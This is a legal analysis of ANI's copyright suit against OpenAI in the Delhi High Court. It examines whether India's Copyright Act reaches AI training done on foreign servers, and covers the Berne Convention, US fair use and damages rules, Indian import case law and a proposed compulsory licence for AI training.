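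This limit matters most for ANI's complaint about harm, because weighing one party's hardship against another's is a matter of discretion. It matters much less for OpenAI's objection, because whether an Indian statute governs copying in America is a question of law. The meaning of "private or personal use" is also a question of law, so *Wander* does not bar ANI's main ground either. The *Myspace* bench gave its own reasoning on the whole case and set aside the single judge's order. The July ruling is also India's first on training a language model, and appeal judges have more reason to decide for themselves when an interim judgment is the first on its subject, since later courts may treat it as settled law.

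The bench may still prefer not to decide the territorial question. If it upholds the fair dealing finding, ANI's challenge on the training claim fails regardless of how that question is answered. Justice Bansal's conclusion was also so tentative that it leaves little to overturn. Even if the third premise is purely a question of law, the first depends on facts that nobody has proved, starting with where the crawler was, so it would be more careful to wait for that evidence.

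If the bench rules on the law, the single judge who conducts the trial will have to follow that ruling, but the bench's view of the facts would remain provisional.

### What changes for publishers and for fair dealing

If OpenAI won clearly, ANI could keep its training claim under the Indian Act only by proving at trial that some of the copying took place in India. Other publishers would be in the same position, including most of the country's large news groups. Jha lists The Times Group, Hindustan Times, India Today Group and The Hindu among the members of the association that intervened for ANI. These publishers could sue in India over chatbot responses to Indian users, but would probably have to sue in the United States over training. There, a copyright owner generally cannot get statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, unless it registered the work before the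 infringement began or soon after publishing it. A foreign news agency may well not have registered its daily reports.

The same win would mean that OpenAI no longer needed Section 52's fair dealing exception for its training, while competitors that train their models in India would still depend on it. If the bench also accepted ANI's narrower reading of Section 52, a foreign company could train abroad on Indian newspapers without regard to the Indian Act, but an Indian company that did the same thing at home would infringe. Developers with a choice would train abroad. Justice Bansal wanted to prevent evasion and protect Indian developers, and the two rulings together would defeat both aims.

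If OpenAI loses on territory but keeps its fair dealing defence, little changes at first, because its conduct would still be lawful. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) reads the July ruling as letting Indian courts reach conduct that is mostly abroad as long as one link touches India. That reach could matter against a developer with a weaker defence, such as one whose chatbot gives users a full substitute for the publisher's reports. Justice Bansal's finding of fairness rested partly on ChatGPT not doing this.

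Losing on both points would expose OpenAI to a real risk of liability for training, but would not automatically lead to an injunction. ANI would still have to show that the balance of convenience favours it and that money could not make up for its loss. Justice Bansal decided both questions against ANI, and under *Wander* those findings are the hardest to overturn on appeal. ANI would more likely gain a stronger position at trial and a better chance of getting its asking price for a licence.

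## The Berne Convention and the law of the country where protection is claimed

OpenAI and Justice Bansal agree that the Copyright Act does not govern acts done abroad. Neither OpenAI's recorded submissions on the servers nor the judge's answer to them mentions a treaty, but lawyers commonly trace the rule to Article 5 of the Berne Convention. India joined the Convention in 1928 and the United States in 1989. Article 5 supports OpenAI less directly than one might expect. It also gives ANI rights in the United States, so the agency might still have recourse there if the Delhi court accepts OpenAI's territorial argument.

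### What Article 5 requires

Article 5(1) requires each member country to protect foreign authors as it protects its own, a duty known as national treatment. In the text published by WIPO, foreign authors get the rights that a country's laws "do now or may hereafter grant to their nationals". If an American newspaper can stop someone in Ohio from copying its articles, ANI can do the same for its own. But ANI's rights there come from American copyright law and are subject to American exceptions.

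The Convention itself also gives foreign authors some minimum rights, including the reproduction right in Article 9. A country may make exceptions to that right only in special cases, and the exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author. According to Fox Mandal's *Delhi High Court holds AI training to be prima facie fair dealing*, Justice Bansal thought his fairness factors broadly matched that article.

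Under Article 5(2), a country cannot make a foreign author register a work, or complete any other formality, before enjoying or enforcing copyright. Protection in each country is also independent of protection in the country of origin, so an Indian ruling that training is fair dealing would not decide whether the same act infringes in America. The extent of protection and the owner's remedies are therefore, in the article's words, "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed".

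Article 5(3) leaves protection in the country of origin to that country's domestic law. For a published work, the country of origin is ordinarily where the owner first published it, which for ANI's articles is presumably India. The Convention therefore gives ANI very little protection in an Indian court. India could give its own news agencies weaker protection than foreign ones without breaching Article 5.

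ANI therefore cannot argue that the Berne Convention obliges a Delhi court to protect it against training in the United States, although nothing in the text of Article 5 forbids India from doing so.

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, incorporates these rules. Its Article 9 requires every WTO member to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the Convention, except for authors' moral rights. WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention* classifies those articles and the Appendix as the substantive provisions.

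TRIPS also made the rules easier to enforce. In June 2000, as Dinwoodie recounts, a WTO panel found that an exemption Congress had added to American copyright law in 1998 violated the Berne rights of music copyright owners. But only governments can bring such complaints, so if American courts treated ANI worse than an American news agency, India would have to file one.

### The court's country or the territory's country

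"The country where protection is claimed" could mean the country where the owner sues or the country for whose territory the owner wants protection. These are usually the same, because owners mostly sue where the copying happened. They differ if ANI sues in Delhi over copies made in Iowa.

Jane Ginsburg, an American copyright scholar, discussed both readings in a 1998 study for WIPO. She reported that most commentators reject the reading that favors the law of the court's country, which is based on the owner's choice to claim protection before that country's judges. Among those who prefer the territorial reading, she cited the French scholars André Lucas, Henri-Jacques Lucas and Henri Desbois.

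Torremans also takes the territorial view in *The law applicable to copyright infringement on the Internet*, arguing that the Convention is mainly about which uses of a work are lawful and only secondarily about lawsuits. A publisher deciding whether to print a book in Vienna needs to know which law applies before anyone has sued. The Austrian Supreme Court said in 1993 that the protecting state "is not the State where the proceedings are pending". The European Union's own rule uses the phrase "for which protection is claimed", which removes the ambiguity.

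Some scholars think Article 5 does not determine which country's law applies. Mireille van Eechoud, for example, reads Article 5(1) as only a ban on discrimination, which would leave each country's courts to use their own rules for choosing the law. Torremans replies that lawyers in 1886 chose between laws by asking how far each one reached. In his view, the drafters also confined each country's law to its own territory when they told each country to treat foreigners as it treated its nationals. He cites the treatise by Sam Ricketson and Ginsburg as reaching a similar conclusion.

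Torremans is probably right about the history, but his argument shows that territoriality is inferred from the treaty rather than stated in it. National courts have also been inconsistent. In 2002 and 2007, France's highest civil court treated infringement as an ordinary wrong and applied the law of the place where the harmful act occurred. In 2013 it returned to Article 5(2) and, according to *French Supreme Court on 5(2) BC* (Spitz, 2013), applied the law of the country where protection is sought even to decide who owned the copyright.

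### What the readings give ANI

If "the country where protection is claimed" means the country whose court hears the case, a Delhi court would apply Indian law to training in America. That law includes the Copyright Act's own territorial limit, which Justice Bansal accepts. Even then, ANI would still have to show a restricted act in India or persuade the court that the Berne Convention overrides the Act. Indian courts do not let a treaty override a statute, though they may use one to interpret an unclear provision.

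On the territorial reading, ANI has to say which country it claims protection for. If it claims protection for India, it must again show that a restricted act took place there. If it claims protection for the United States, American law governs the copies on American servers.

Torremans gives the example of a painting that stays in one country while someone in another country publishes photographs of it without permission. The law of the second country governs. An appeal court in Milan reached this result in 1997, when it applied Italian law to reproductions made in Italy of Emil Nolde works that had remained in Germany. On Torremans's approach, ANI's point about its website in India does not settle which law applies, because that depends on where someone reproduces the content.

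Article 9 of the Convention covers reproduction in any manner or form but does not say where a copy is made when the text crosses a border. In her WIPO study, Ginsburg acknowledged this gap and considered applying either the law of every country that receives an infringing transmission or only the law of the country where the infringement originated. A 1993 European directive on satellite broadcasting takes the second approach and treats the broadcast as happening where the broadcaster sends the signal up to the satellite.

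Ginsburg's main example was a website that offers a French book to readers around the world. With a crawler, the accused infringer receives the text instead of sending it. If OpenAI ran its crawler in the United States, the infringement began there, when somebody started the program, and the copies arrived there too. Either of Ginsburg's rules would then point to American law for the training copies. ANI could try the satellite rule, since its articles may have been sent from an Indian server. But that rule requires a sender who is responsible for the transmission, and it is hard to describe OpenAI that way.

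### How India carries out the Convention

India gives effect to the Convention through Section 40 of the Copyright Act, which allows the central government, by a published order, to apply the Act to foreign works as if they had first been published in India. The current order, the International Copyright Order, 1999, covers works from Berne and WTO countries, among others. Under the order, The New York Times, for example, can sue in Delhi over copies made there.

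Section 40 of the Indian Act concerns the power to extend copyright to foreign works, not to acts committed abroad. It therefore does not help The New York Times sue under the Act over copying in San Francisco. It is also irrelevant to ANI, whose articles already have Indian copyright because they are Indian works.

### Suing in America

ANI's obvious alternative is to sue in the United States under American law. The American location of OpenAI's servers, which is OpenAI's strongest fact in Delhi, would help ANI there, because OpenAI has relied on it in Delhi and could hardly tell an American judge that the training happened elsewhere.

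Section 104 of the US Copyright Act protects works from treaty countries, including India. According to the section's text on OpenJurist, nobody can claim a right in such a work under the Berne Convention itself, so ANI would have to rely on the American statute.

ANI would first have to prove ownership, presumably under Indian law. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a New York appeals court used Russian law to decide who owned hundreds of articles that a Russian-language newspaper in New York had copied from Russian publications, and American law to decide whether the newspaper had infringed. Under Russian law, newspapers did not have the rights they claimed in individual articles, but the news agency Itar-Tass did own its employees' reports. The Indian Act leaves journalists employed by a newspaper or magazine with some of the rights in what they write, so ANI would need to show that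 this rule does not cover news agencies, or produce assignments from its reporters.

Registration rules in the United States should not keep ANI out of court. An owner must register a "United States work" before suing, but as Ginsburg (2009) explains, Article 5(2) prevents the United States from demanding this for foreign works. She was discussing a dispute over photographs that their owner, Moberg, had published on a German website. The defendants argued that publishing online means publishing everywhere at once, which would have made the photographs United States works. A federal court in Delaware ruled for Moberg, but a Florida court later accepted an argument like the defendants' in another case.

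ANI can probably avoid that dispute. When an owner publishes a work in several Berne countries simultaneously, its country of origin under Article 5(4) is the one with the shortest term of protection. Indian copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 60 years and American copyright for life plus 70, so India would still be the country of origin of an article published in both countries at once. American law uses a similar comparison to define a United States work.

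Damages are a bigger problem because statutory damages depend on early registration. They run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum, 10,000 articles would bring $7.5 million, the amount ANI asked for a licence. But an article copied as soon as it appears qualifies only if it is registered within three months of publication. Foreign owners get no general exemption, and a New York court applied the rule to them in 2009 in a case against YouTube by the Premier League, England's top football competition.

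In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle with book authors for having downloaded pirated copies. The settlement covered only books whose copyright owners had registered them in time.

Without timely registration, ANI could still ask for an injunction, its actual loss and any of OpenAI's profits that it could connect to the copying. The loss would probably be a reasonable licence fee. OpenAI's deals with the Financial Times and the Associated Press would help show what that fee might be, but OpenAI would reply that ANI's articles were a tiny part of the training data.

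ANI also faces a deadline in the United States, where a copyright owner has three years to sue. Many courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. ANI asked OpenAI to stop crawling its site in October 2024, so for copying it knew about then, the period may run out around October 2027. Suing in Delhi would not ordinarily pause this period. If ANI waits for a final Indian ruling on territory, it could lose the American claim, so filing a protective suit in the United States would be safer.

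### Fair use

Fair use is the broad American exception to copyright. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on whether training an AI model qualifies, and the trial judges who have considered the question have reasoned quite differently from one another.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. ANI gains little from the second holding, since its articles were openly available on the web. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the plaintiffs had produced so little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing work. That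 theory suits novelists better than a news agency, because a model can write a passable novel but cannot do the on-the-ground reporting that news requires.

Both judges also refused to count the lost chance to sell training licences as market harm, and that loss is a large part of ANI's complaint. The US Copyright Office was more favourable to owners in a May 2025 report, saying that an available licensing market would weigh against fair use.

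ANI could cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a Delaware judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025. Ross had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to build a rival search tool. The judge stressed that the tool was not generative AI. Ross appealed the decision. ANI has already cited New York cases to the Delhi High Court, including *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), in which a news monitoring service lost its fair use defence. But Meltwater had sent parts of the articles to its customers, so the case is more useful for ANI's claim about outputs than for its claim about copies that stay inside OpenAI.

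These rulings probably favour OpenAI on training, though not strongly. ANI's position in Delhi is currently little better, since Justice Bansal provisionally found the same conduct to be fair dealing.

### Could a Delhi court apply American law?

ANI might prefer to bring the American claim in Delhi. The best-known authority for this is *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011), from the UK Supreme Court. Andrew Ainsworth made the Stormtrooper helmets for the first Star Wars film, and decades later he sold replicas from England, some to Americans. Lucasfilm lost under British copyright law because the court did not consider the helmets sculptures. But the court also held that English judges could hear Lucasfilm's claim for infringement of American copyright. An old rule prevents English courts from deciding title to foreign land, and the judges saw no good reason to extend it to copyright, which does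 not depend on a grant from a foreign state.

Indian courts often find UK decisions persuasive but need not follow them. India's Code of Civil Procedure also lets civil courts try all civil suits unless some law bars them. No leading Indian decision seems to settle whether this power covers claims for infringing foreign copyright.

Jurisdiction over Ainsworth was easy to establish because he lived in England, but ANI would have a harder time with OpenAI. Section 62(2), which lets ANI sue where it is based, covers suits under the Indian Act, so for an American claim ANI would have to use the general rule in Section 20 of the Code. The copying in America would not give ANI a cause of action in Delhi, so it would have to show that OpenAI carries on business in Delhi. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would open an office in New Delhi, which may help in a new suit, unless the office belongs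 to an Indian subsidiary rather than to the company that trained the models.

The rule for choosing the law is a more serious obstacle. For wrongs committed abroad, Indian courts have tended to follow an older English rule that the act must be wrongful both where it happened and under the law of the court's own country. In *Def Lepp Music v. Stuart-Brown* (1986), an English judge found that copying abroad could not meet that test, because British copyright covers only acts in Britain. The English Court of Appeal later avoided this result, and Parliament abolished the rule for most wrongs in 1995, well before *Lucasfilm*. India has passed no similar statute.

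A Delhi judge could relax the rule by asking whether the copying would have infringed copyright if it had happened in India. But ANI would then have to win under both laws, defeating the Indian defence of fair dealing and the American defence of fair use. It would also have to prove American law through expert witnesses, because Indian courts treat foreign law as a question of fact. A Munich court was willing to hear American claims against Suno, but ANI could not safely assume the Delhi High Court would do the same.

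### How much of a remedy ANI would have

If the court accepted OpenAI's territorial argument, ANI could still pursue its output claim in Delhi and bring its training claim in the United States, where the courts clearly have jurisdiction over OpenAI. Fair use and the limits on damages would put ANI at a disadvantage there, but most foreign owners accept these disadvantages when someone copies their work in the United States.

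A small Hindi newspaper is in a different position, because its reasonable licence fee might come to a few thousand dollars, while an American copyright suit can easily cost millions. It could join other publishers in a class action, but without timely registration it might not share in a settlement like Anthropic's. Since 2024 the US Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates together, which makes registration affordable for future articles but does not help with those already used to train existing models.

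An Indian judgment on the training claim might also be hard to enforce in the United States. Ginsburg explains in her study for WIPO that American courts generally enforce a foreign award of money only if the foreign court's jurisdiction over the defendant meets American standards. She doubted that they would enforce a French judgment if the court's jurisdiction rested only on the plaintiff's French nationality. Section 62(2) raises a similar problem because it lets ANI sue wherever ANI does business. OpenAI's Indian customers give the Delhi court a firmer basis for jurisdiction over the output claim, but they have less to do with copying in America. ANI might therefore have to collect any damages for training from OpenAI's assets and revenue in India.

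## How far the Copyright Act reaches: its text, imported copies and proposed changes

OpenAI's third premise is that the Copyright Act does not govern acts done abroad. The Berne Convention leaves India free to decide how far its copyright law reaches, so support for the premise has to come from the Act itself. The premise is probably right, but Section 1(2), which OpenAI relies on, is weak evidence for it. The Act's rules on imported copies are better evidence.

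### The words of the Act

Section 1(2) of *The Copyright Act, 1957* (India Code, 1957; text as of June 2026) reads, "It extends to the whole of India." Most Indian statutes contain a clause like this, mainly to identify the parts of the country where the statute is in force. A footnote records that the Act took effect in Goa in 1965 and in Sikkim in 1979, in each case some years after the territory became part of India. The clause establishes that the Act applies in Sikkim, but it doesn't obviously settle how a court in Delhi should treat a server in Iowa.

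Section 13(1) helps OpenAI more. It provides that copyright "shall subsist throughout India", which suggests that ANI's right under the Act exists only in India. But where a right exists is a separate question from where someone can infringe it. The British Copyright Act of 1956 dealt with both by confining the owner's right to acts done in the United Kingdom or in other countries to which that Act extended. India's Parliament passed its own Act a year later and put no such words in Section 14.

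The import rules are clearer. Under Section 51(b)(iv), importing infringing copies into India infringes copyright. Until 2012, Section 53 also let the Registrar of Copyrights, a government official, ban the import of copies made outside India "which if made in India would infringe copyright". Parliament assumed that making those copies abroad had not infringed Indian copyright, since it would not have needed the hypothetical "if made in India" had the Act already applied there. Parliament replaced Section 53 in 2012 with a new customs procedure, but nothing in the new text suggests that it had abandoned this assumption.

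Section 40A, which Parliament added in 1999, fits the same pattern. It lets the government protect foreign performances "in like manner as if they took place in India". The section covers which performances qualify for protection, so it is at most indirect evidence about infringement, but it shows that Parliament used express words when it wanted an event abroad to count as an Indian one.

ANI could point to Section 19, which requires a written transfer of copyright to state its "territorial extent". If it does not, the law presumes that the transfer extends within India. ANI could argue that this presumption would be unnecessary if Indian copyright never extended any further. But authors often sign a single contract covering their rights in many countries, and the presumption is probably there to stop a publisher from claiming the foreign rights when the contract does not mention them.

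So the Act's text supports OpenAI's third premise, but ANI can still argue that the Act partly covers a reproduction that began on an Indian server.

### The Information Technology Act

Comparing the Copyright Act with the Information Technology Act, 2000, which covers hacking and other computer misuse, gives OpenAI a further argument. Section 1(2) of the Information Technology Act extends it to the whole of India, as the Copyright Act's own section 1(2) does, but also applies it to offences and contraventions that anyone commits outside India. Section 75 limits this to conduct involving a computer, computer system or computer network located in India. The Act therefore covers a person in Bucharest who hacks a bank's server in Pune.

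There is a good argument against the view that Section 1(2) of the Copyright Act, on its own, covers acts on a foreign server. If the words "the whole of India" already covered acts abroad, Parliament would have had no reason to add the rest.

It is harder to show that Parliament's silence in the Copyright Act was a choice. The legislators of 1957 could not have been drawing a contrast with the Information Technology Act of 2000. The better evidence is from 2012, when Parliament heavily revised the Copyright Act and added exceptions for transient electronic storage, but took nothing from Section 75 of the Information Technology Act. By then it had also amended the Information Technology Act to preserve the rights of copyright owners, so it had considered how the two statutes fit together. But Parliament may have omitted a provision like Section 75 because nobody raised the subject, and hardly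 anyone in 2012 was worrying about language models trained abroad.

Parliament had a reason to treat hacking and copyright differently. A bank in Pune may have no useful remedy in a hacker's country, whereas the Berne Convention gives an Indian author rights in almost every country where someone might copy a book. There was therefore less need for Indian copyright law to cover copying abroad.

Parliament showed in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 that it can regulate what a company like OpenAI does abroad. That Act covers the processing of personal data outside India when the processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A similar clause in the Copyright Act would probably cover ChatGPT's training, but the Copyright Act has none, and a court that read one in would be legislating.

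A clause modelled on Section 75 would help ANI only if ANI could show that the copying involved a computer in India. If the server that supplied its articles was in India, ANI might also have a separate claim under Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which makes anyone who copies data from a computer without permission liable to pay compensation. OpenAI would reply that a public website gives everybody permission to download its pages.

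### What Parliament could do, and what it has done

Article 245(1) of the Constitution empowers Parliament to make laws "for the whole or any part of the territory of India". Under Article 245(2), no law Parliament makes is invalid "on the ground that it would have extra-territorial operation".

In *GVK INDS. Ltd. & ANR Vs The Income Tax Officer & ANR* (2011), five judges of the Supreme Court of India considered how far this power goes. The tax authorities had told an Indian company to withhold tax from a payment to a foreign company. The Indian company first challenged the tax provision as unconstitutional but later dropped the challenge. The Attorney General still asked the judges to reconsider *Electronics Corporation of India* (1989), which required every Indian law to have some connection with India. He argued that a sovereign legislature has full power to make laws about events abroad,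 and that Indian courts cannot set such laws aside on that ground.

The Supreme Court of India rejected this, but it also declined to read the 1989 ruling narrowly. That ruling said the "provocation" for a law must lie within India, which could have stopped Parliament from dealing with, for example, pollution or terrorism that starts abroad and harms people in India. The court relied instead on the word "for" in Article 245(1). Parliament legislates for India when it acts for the benefit of people there, wherever the problem begins, but it cannot legislate for another country.

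Parliament can legislate on events abroad if they have, or are likely to have, some effect on India or Indians, and it need not show that the effect is significant. The link need only be real and "not illusory or fanciful", according to the conclusions quoted in *GVK Industries Ltd vs. ITO*, a tax-law site's note on the case. A law requiring American companies to pay for training on Indian newspapers if they sold the resulting chatbot to Indians would easily pass this test.

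But Parliament's power to make a law helps ANI only if Parliament has already used it. Article 245(2) protects a statute from challenge once a court has decided what it means, but gives the court no reason to choose the wider meaning. In *GVK*, the tax provision itself reached foreign companies by treating certain fees that Indian residents pay them as income arising in India. The Copyright Act has no comparable provision for articles copied abroad.

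The chain-of-events reasoning in the July ruling seems to apply the *GVK* test to the wrong question. The links Justice Bansal found between India and the American storage would show that Parliament has the power to regulate that storage. If they also showed that Parliament had done so, every Indian statute would cover anything abroad that affected India, and the extra words in Section 1(2) of the Information Technology Act would be redundant.

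*GVK* would help ANI more once ANI had proved an act of copying in India. The judges distinguished laws about foreign events from laws about Indian events that a court has to enforce abroad, and they saw no constitutional objection to the second kind. If a contractor had saved ANI's articles on a machine in Mumbai, for example, OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that the order to pay would have to be enforced against it in California.

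### Cassettes on the way to Kathmandu

The import rules have produced two well-known decisions, both from 1984 and both about physical goods. In the Supreme Court of India's *Gramophone Company of India Ltd. Vs. Birendra Bahadur Pandey & Ors*, a Singapore company had shipped recorded cassettes to a buyer in Kathmandu through the port of Calcutta, because Nepal has no coast. Some of the packaging had broken open at the port, and the Gramophone Company, which owned the copyright in many Indian recordings, learned that a substantial number of the cassettes appeared to be pirated.

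The company asked the Registrar to ban the import under the old Section 53. When he was slow to act, it went to the Calcutta High Court, where a single judge let it inspect the cassettes and told the Registrar to decide the application. A Division Bench reversed that order, reasoning that goods passing through India to Nepal had not mixed with other property in the country and so did not count as imports.

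The Supreme Court of India restored the single judge's order. It held that "import" in Sections 51 and 53 means bringing something into India from outside, whether the importer intends to sell it there or send it on. India's transit treaties with Nepal did not prevent this, because they let India take measures to protect literary and artistic property.

The Indian Act applied to the cassettes because they had arrived in Calcutta. The Registrar had to ask whether they would have infringed copyright if made in India. Although the Court called them pirated, it did not matter whether their maker had broken Singapore law.

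ANI could cite the case to show that a brief presence in India is enough. But ANI's articles left India rather than entering it, if they were ever on a server there, and the Copyright Act contains no rule against exporting a work. Parliament also narrowed the ruling in 2012, when it excluded "goods in transit" from the customs procedure in the new Section 53.

### American paperbacks in Delhi

The Delhi High Court's *Penguin Books Ltd. vs India Book Distributors And Ors* (1984) concerned copies that were lawful where the publisher made them. Penguin, the British publisher, held exclusive rights to publish 23 titles in India. India Book Distributors was importing American editions of 13 of them and selling them for less than Penguin's own editions.

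Penguin had lost before a single judge. It had agreed to a court order in an American antitrust case that stopped publishers from restricting the export of lawfully published books, and the judge thought this prevented it from objecting in India. Justice Avadh Behari Rohatgi disagreed on appeal, writing that the American order had no effect outside the United States because copyright law "is a territorial concept and each nation has its own laws". An importer must obey the law of the country where it takes the books.

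He granted an injunction against further imports but let the distributors sell their existing stock. He accepted that they were not guilty of primary infringement, since they had not printed the books. They infringed by importing the books and selling them to the public in India without Penguin's licence. He considered it "of little consequence" whether the books had been lawfully published in America.

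The events in *Penguin* ran in the opposite direction to those in ANI's training claim, starting with printing in America and ending with sale in Delhi. Justice Rohatgi considered each stage separately instead of treating them as one connected series under Indian law. He left the printing to American law and asked whether the import and the sale each infringed in India. A judge taking the same approach would leave storage in Iowa to American law and look for a restricted act among the steps that took place in India.

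*Penguin* helps OpenAI most, but it also suggests that if American courts decide training is fair use, their decision would not protect anything OpenAI does in India with the resulting model.

The ruling is not the strongest precedent, because Justice Rohatgi was deciding on interim relief and said that his views would not prejudice either side at trial. His treatment of lawful foreign editions is also open to dispute. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, points out that Section 14 does not give the owner a right to import, and that the right to issue copies to the public now excludes copies "already in circulation". That criticism concerns what a buyer may do with a genuine book, so it does not affect the court's view that printing in America was a matter for American law.

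### A model as an imported copy

ANI could make another argument based on *Penguin* and *Gramophone*. It could accept that Indian law does not govern the training, but argue that the trained model is itself an infringing copy, which OpenAI brings into India by offering ChatGPT there. Getty Images made a similar claim in England about an image-generating model.

Under Section 2(m), an infringing copy of an article is a "reproduction" of it made or imported in breach of the Act. OpenAI denies that its models store the articles, so ANI would have to show that a model had memorised a particular article well enough to reproduce a substantial part of it. ANI might be able to show this for a few reports that many newspapers carried, since models tend to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. This would be much harder for the thousands of routine stories that appeared once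 or twice.

Even a memorised article is not necessarily an infringing copy. Section 51(b) forbids the import of infringing copies, but Section 2(m) defines an infringing copy partly as one imported in breach of the Act, so the definition is circular. In *Penguin*, Justice Rohatgi avoided this problem by borrowing what he called "the acid test" from Section 53, which was whether the copy would have infringed if it had been made in India. Parliament deleted that test from Section 53 in 2012 and did not replace it. A court would probably still apply a similar test, since the import rule makes little sense without one.

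The result of that test would again depend on fair dealing. On Justice Bansal's provisional view, neither a model trained in Delhi nor one imported from America would be an infringing copy. But his reasons might not apply to a company that distributes a model containing recognisable articles, since it is no longer keeping them private.

The most obvious problem with treating the model as an imported copy is that OpenAI normally sends its users only answers, not the model. If the server that runs the model is in Texas, nobody has brought the model into India, as the Supreme Court of India's definition of "import" requires. The answers do reach India, but whether they infringe copyright is part of the separate claim about outputs.

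The position changes if the model's files reach India. OpenAI might install a model on a server in Mumbai to give Indian customers faster answers, and since August 2025 it has offered two smaller models, gpt-oss, that anyone can download. Unlike an imported book, a file sent to India is copied by the computer that receives it. If the model contains an ANI article, installing it in Mumbai would therefore be a reproduction in India, and ANI could rely on Section 51(a) without proving an import. With a download, the user makes the copy, so ANI would have to argue that OpenAI authorised the copying or issued copies to the public.

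Section 58 may also make a judge hesitate to treat a model as an infringing copy, because infringing copies belong to the copyright owner, who can sue to recover them. If one memorised article made the whole model an infringing copy, ANI could claim to own OpenAI's installed model, and so could every other publisher with an article in it. Courts usually try to avoid such results, and might do so here by treating only part of the model as the copy.

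This route would also give ANI less than it seeks in its training claim. It would cover only memorised articles in models installed in India, and OpenAI could end the problem by serving Indian users from Singapore. The training copies in America would remain outside the Act.

### The proposal for a compulsory licence

The government is considering a scheme that could make the place of training matter less. According to Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model*, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright, published the first part of a working paper on generative AI, "One Nation One License One Payment", on 8 December 2025 and gave the public 30 days to comment.

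The paper recommends a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any work they have lawful access to, including publicly available web pages, without permission. Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* explains that copyright owners could not opt out and would receive a royalty fixed under the statute. A central body, provisionally called the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect and distribute the money. The committee behind the paper rejected a free exception for training because it feared that people would produce less good work if developers could use it for free, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*.

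In February 2024 the commerce ministry considered existing law adequate and held that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside the statutory exceptions, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critical post from the law blog SpicyIP. The working paper instead concludes that the Act has no clear exception for AI training, according to Takshashila's *DPIIT's attempt at bridging AI training and copyright* (2025).

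Developers would not have to pay for training alone. Free Press Journal reports that they would pay only once they launched a product commercially, while Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?* says they would pay once the product becomes "commercially viable". The difference could be worth a lot of money, since an AI company can sell a product for years before making a profit on it.

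Commercial launch would be a convenient trigger for payment when a model is trained abroad. A company can launch a product in India no matter where it trained the model, and the launch is easy to prove, unlike the path a crawler took years earlier. Under *GVK*, Parliament could certainly tie a payment to the launch.

Calling the payment a licence fee creates a difficulty, however, because a developer needs a licence only for something that would otherwise infringe. If OpenAI is right that the Indian Act does not govern training in America, it needs no Indian licence to train there. To reach foreign developers, Parliament would have to extend the Act expressly to their training or charge them for selling their models in India, and such a charge would be closer to a levy than a copyright licence. Otherwise, only companies that trained in India would have to pay.

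Accounts of the proposal focus on which works developers may use and when they pay, and leave unclear whether the licence would cover a model trained wholly abroad. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from India's Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation, has a separate section on "Applicability & Territoriality". Parliament would also have to decide whether to base the royalty on a company's worldwide revenue or only on what it earns in India.

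Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the working paper left open whether fair dealing already covers training. If Justice Bansal is right in his ruling that it does, developers have little reason to want the proposed licence, which they would have to pay for. He also thought that building a language model would be uneconomic if training required licences from multiple sources. That is a fair objection to negotiating with every publisher, but a weaker one to a single licence that covers them all.

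The proposal has not become law. AZB & Partners noted on 5 August 2026 that the paper had no legal force and that Parliament had enacted no amendment, and no outlet appears to have reported one since. An amendment could affect what OpenAI did with ANI's articles only if it expressly covered past training. The response from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation treats retroactive royalties as a separate issue. Without that express coverage, the Delhi High Court will have to decide ANI's training claim under the present Act.

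## Indian internet cases: from Exphar to Telegram

*Penguin* and *Gramophone* were about books and cassettes that physically arrived in India. On the internet, a work can reach an Indian user from a server that stays abroad, and Indian courts have readily heard the resulting disputes. The decisions that Justice Bansal cited against OpenAI came from two of those disputes. But Indian judges have treated a foreign server as no obstacle only when people in India were receiving the work or when the sole question was whether the court could hear the suit. ANI's training claim, by contrast, is about copies that no Indian user has seen.

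### Two cases about where to sue

In *Exphar v. Eupharma* (2004), a dispute between drug companies over packaging, the Delhi High Court had held that it lacked jurisdiction. The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner a place to sue in addition to those in the Code of Civil Procedure.

The Court added that a judge ruling on a jurisdictional objection before trial must assume that the facts in the plaint are true. This rule favours plaintiffs, which matters when reading the later cases.

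*Exphar* did not involve servers, and the Court had no reason to consider which country's law applied, so the decision supports only ANI's right to sue in Delhi.

*Banyan Tree v. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009) involved a website, but the defendants were Indian. A Singapore hotel company sued the developers of a retreat near Hyderabad for passing off, which means misleading customers by trading under someone else's name. Neither side was based in Delhi. In its pleading, which the Delhi High Court quoted, the company relied on Section 20 of the Code and said the defendants were soliciting business in Delhi under the name "BANYAN TREE RETREAT".

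The case went to a Division Bench with several questions, including whether, in the Delhi High Court's words, it could hear the suit "in the absence of a long arm statute", a law that extends a court's power to defendants elsewhere. The bench held that access to the website from Delhi was not enough. According to PSA Legal's *Jurisdiction of world wide web*, the plaintiff had to show that the defendants used the site to seek commercial transactions with its visitors, and that they had specifically targeted the place where the suit was filed and harmed the plaintiff there.

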